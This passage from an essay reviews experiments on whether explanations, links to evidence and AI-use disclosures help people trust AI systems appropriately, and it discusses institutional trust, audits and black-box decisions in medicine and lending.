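With persuasive explanations, acceptance rises from 80 to 96, but users make no more correct decisions than before. They also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The share of right answers they follow rises from 87.5% to 97.5%, while the share of wrong answers they follow rises from 50% to 90%. If following a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, total harm rises from 30 to 38. A company that measured only acceptance would prefer the persuasive explanations to those in the last column, where users accept no more answers than they did without explanations but are much better at choosing which ones to accept.

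### Apartments and beer reviews

Before chatbots became common, researchers ran such experiments with smaller models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula. Some people saw the formula, which in its simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. Everyone received practically the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

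People who saw the simplest formula were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they didn't follow it more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a longer formula, even though following it exactly would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment they did report slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so a questionnaire about trust can mislead about what people will do.

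The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula overpriced because it ignored how odd that combination is. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct this mistake. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout, or when people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the formula's.

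This result is awkward for Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models for important decisions, because seeing a simple model made participants worse at catching a large mistake. But the researchers had found the flaw by reading the formula and noticing how much it added to the price for each bathroom. The formula helped people who were looking for faults in it, but not people who were using it to price a dozen apartments. The participants also received a flat fee regardless of accuracy, and a judge or loan officer might take more care.

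Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paid participants for accuracy in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*. Explanations had looked so useful in earlier studies, they write, because the AI was usually far more accurate than the people, and anything that made people follow it improved their results. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with AI help 75% and the AI alone 87%. Explanations improved people's accuracy, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate.

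Bansal and colleagues therefore chose AI systems about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from an American law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

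Explanations generally made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, explaining only its recommended answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions but more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot. The researchers also added the case for the alternative whenever the AI was unsure. This reduced blind agreement but didn't significantly improve people's decisions, even when one of the researchers wrote or selected the explanations.

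*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a later meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 studies and had similar findings. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and giving people explanations made no significant difference. The analysis compared studies that differed in many other ways, so it could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, so the results are also weak evidence about chatbots.

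### Explanations from chatbots

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. These explanations give reasons to accept the answer but may not describe how the model reached it. Two recent experiments measured how such explanations affect people who can't easily check an answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

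*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge answers by DeepSeek's R1 to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The five groups of 25 saw different explanations.

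| Study | What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| | Links | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| | Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| | Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
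| | Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(Since half the answers in each study were wrong, some of these percentages follow from others that the researchers report.)

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. With links, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%.

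People benefited from links even though 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people click more. The researchers took their links from a search engine and checked that they were real and relevant, whereas a chatbot that invents its sources could seem just as authoritative without providing the same benefit.

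Some explanations helped people reject wrong answers by visibly contradicting themselves. In one example, Theta generated the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which make Brazil's share about half. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself like this, 70% of people accepted the answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Developers who make explanations more coherent without making the answers more accurate would remove this warning.

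Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than those who saw only the answer, and wrong answers 2 points more often. Their decisions were as accurate as those of people who saw two-sided explanations. "False trust," which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation.

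Presenting both sides may be useful when mistakes have serious consequences, because the group shown both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But with 25 people in each group, a six-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Showing people the evidence for a chatbot's answers can also change their trust in it without measurably changing their behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that matches each claim in a chatbot's answer to a scholarly question with its evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the chatbot less when they used the tool, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much they relied on it. Lower trust may have been the right response, because the tool exposed errors.

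People in an experiment know they are supposed to judge the answers, whereas *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 recorded exchanges between people and chatbots. Where a user replied to a claim that could be checked, the chatbot's answer had invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of cases but included a web address in only 1.33%. The records may have lost some links, so the gap could be smaller. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases, but this includes asking the same chatbot whether it was sure, which only produces another answer from the same source. The records don't show who opened a link or looked elsewhere.

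For policy, requiring links to evidence seems more promising than requiring written explanations. A fluent paragraph could satisfy a duty to explain every answer while making people less careful. Attached evidence at least gives the careful minority something to check, provided it is real.

### When honesty about AI costs trust

Many transparency rules require only a notice that somebody used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how such notices affect trust in the person who gives them. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed AI use.

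Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the notice said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the result. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* similarly reports that learning a news organisation had used AI tended to affect readers more than any detailed reassurance about how or why.

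Schilke and Reimann later investigated the reasons in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*. A person who discloses AI use seems to be departing from the normal way of doing the job. Others then see her as less committed to the work, and the result as a less authentic expression of her own judgement. They are mostly reacting to how she worked, and can react this way even if the work is just as good.

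By Jacovi and Miller's test, part of the lost trust is hard to justify, because if the grades are as accurate as before, a student has no evidence for trusting them less. But he may care about more than accuracy and think he is owed a reader who takes an interest in his essay. If he believed he had one, his earlier trust rested on a mistake that the notice corrected. He can now ask how the professor checked the grades or request a second reading, which he would have had no reason to do without the notice.

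A notice can therefore serve the public even if it makes the person who gives it less popular. Judging disclosure rules by whether they raise trust would be a mistake, because a rule that revealed something people object to would then count as a failure.

The trust penalty for disclosing AI use creates a bad incentive, because people who conceal their use successfully avoid it. Suppose a designer loses 18 points of her clients' trust if she discloses and 30 if somebody else exposes her. (The 30 is invented, because the published summaries contain no single figure for exposure.) If she cares only about trust, she is better off concealing whenever the chance of exposure is below 60%. A compulsory disclosure rule helps only if people expect to be caught breaking it, and AI use is difficult to detect in a finished text or picture. If everybody did comply, though, a designer who used AI would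 at least no longer lose clients to one who used it secretly.

Reimann and Schilke told Ober that the trust penalty for disclosing AI use may shrink as the technology becomes more common and people understand it better. They advise employers to make AI use a normal and legitimate part of work. This would probably reduce the penalty, but it could also make people less alert in cases where they should object.

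### Trust in companies and regulators

None of these experiments shows whether people trust the companies that build AI or the officials who supervise them. A user can believe a chatbot's answer about the Space Needle and still doubt that the company will handle her data honestly, or think the company is honest but its chatbot is unreliable.

Surveys find that Americans have little trust in the institutions that develop and regulate AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among AI experts, the figures were 55% and 53%. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, 32% of Americans said they trust AI. Trusting News cites this figure as context for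 readers' reactions, but it is hard to interpret because respondents might have been thinking of a chatbot's answers, its maker or the whole industry.

The public's caution may be fairly sensible, given how little some companies disclose. Officials often treat low figures like these as a problem that transparency should solve, but they would be a problem only if the companies deserved more trust than they get. Transparency could usefully help people tell companies apart, so that they trust honest companies more and careless ones less. An average over "US companies" can't show whether this is happening.

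An experimenter could adapt Jacovi and Miller's protocol to test whether people's trust in a company depends on the accuracy of its disclosures. One group would read an accurate disclosure. A second would read one of the same length that an independent reviewer had found misleading, along with a short statement of that finding. If both groups trusted the company equally, the disclosures would be working as advertising. A third group would read the misleading disclosure without the reviewer's finding, which would show how much the finding changes trust.

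The effect of transparency on trust probably depends a great deal on specialists, since most people leave safety reports to them. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor* argues that an audit isn't worth having if it encourages trust in the untrustworthy. An AI auditor should therefore expect to reduce trust in some of the companies it examines. If its reports never do, either all the companies are excellent or the auditor is ineffective.

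### Trust without an explanation

People also trust many things they can't explain, because those things have worked before. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, builds on this point in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and were right to do so because they could see that it worked. But plausible theories about the causes of disease have often led doctors to useless or harmful treatments. London concludes that patients gain more from careful tests of a medical AI system's accuracy than from a requirement that doctors understand it.

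The experiments on explanations partly support him. If explanations often fail to help people recognise wrong answers, a patient may be safer with a tool that has passed a good trial than with one that gives reasons. Jacovi and Miller also accept performance as a basis for warranted trust. The evidence can come from an expert's opinion, results in actual use or a set of test cases. It justifies trust only if the tests resemble the cases the model will later be used on and measure what the user cares about. A model that is accurate on average may still fail a particular group of patients, so fairness has to be tested separately.

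The apartment formula shows how tests can mislead. It accounted for 82% of the variation in prices, but the data contained few apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, so nobody could tell from that figure that the formula would fail on them. Anyone who read the formula could have predicted the failure. A developer can keep testing a model after release, when real cases provide the most realistic test, but the developer doesn't control which cases turn up. A rare and dangerous one may appear for the first time when somebody is already relying on the answer.

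Some decisions can't be checked against outcomes. If a bank approves 80,000 loans and refuses 20,000, it will find out how many of the 80,000 borrowers default, but not how many of the 20,000 refused applicants would have repaid. Its model could look excellent while wrongly refusing thousands of people. London's argument therefore works better for diagnosis, which doctors can often confirm with further tests, than for credit, where the evidence is missing for the refused applicants, the people who have reason to complain.

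Refused applicants also have a claim to an explanation, however accurate the system is. CK, the Austrian customer, wanted to know why a company had turned her down. Telling her that its scores were right 95% of the time wouldn't have answered her, because hers might have been among the other 5%. Even if her score was right, she could still want to know whether it depended on something it shouldn't, such as her sex or address. A record of success may satisfy both a patient and her doctor, because both want her to get well, but a lender and a refused applicant want different things, and the lender has power over the applicant. I think people in that position owe each other reasons, but this is a moral claim that experiments on accuracy can't settle.

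In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues object that we don't hold people to this standard, even though human decisions are opaque too. A judge can't inspect her own brain. She explains a sentence by describing her beliefs and aims in ordinary terms, often after the decision, and she may be wrong about what influenced her. If we accept such reasons from a judge, Zerilli and colleagues see no basis for demanding a full account of an AI system's inner workings.

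They are right about the full account, which a refused applicant couldn't use anyway. But an AI system's reasons may still need more checking than a person's. A loan officer's prejudice affects the applicants he sees, and his colleagues may decide differently, whereas a bank that uses one model for every application repeats the same error each time. The officer also knows that he can be questioned, retrained or dismissed.

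A more practical reason to ask more of a machine than of a loan officer is that the machine is easier to test. A bank can rerun an application through the machine with only the postcode changed, but it can't ask the officer to forget the applicant and decide again. To find out whether postcodes influence the officer, the bank has to compare many of his past decisions or send him made-up applications, and even then it may not learn what decided any single case.
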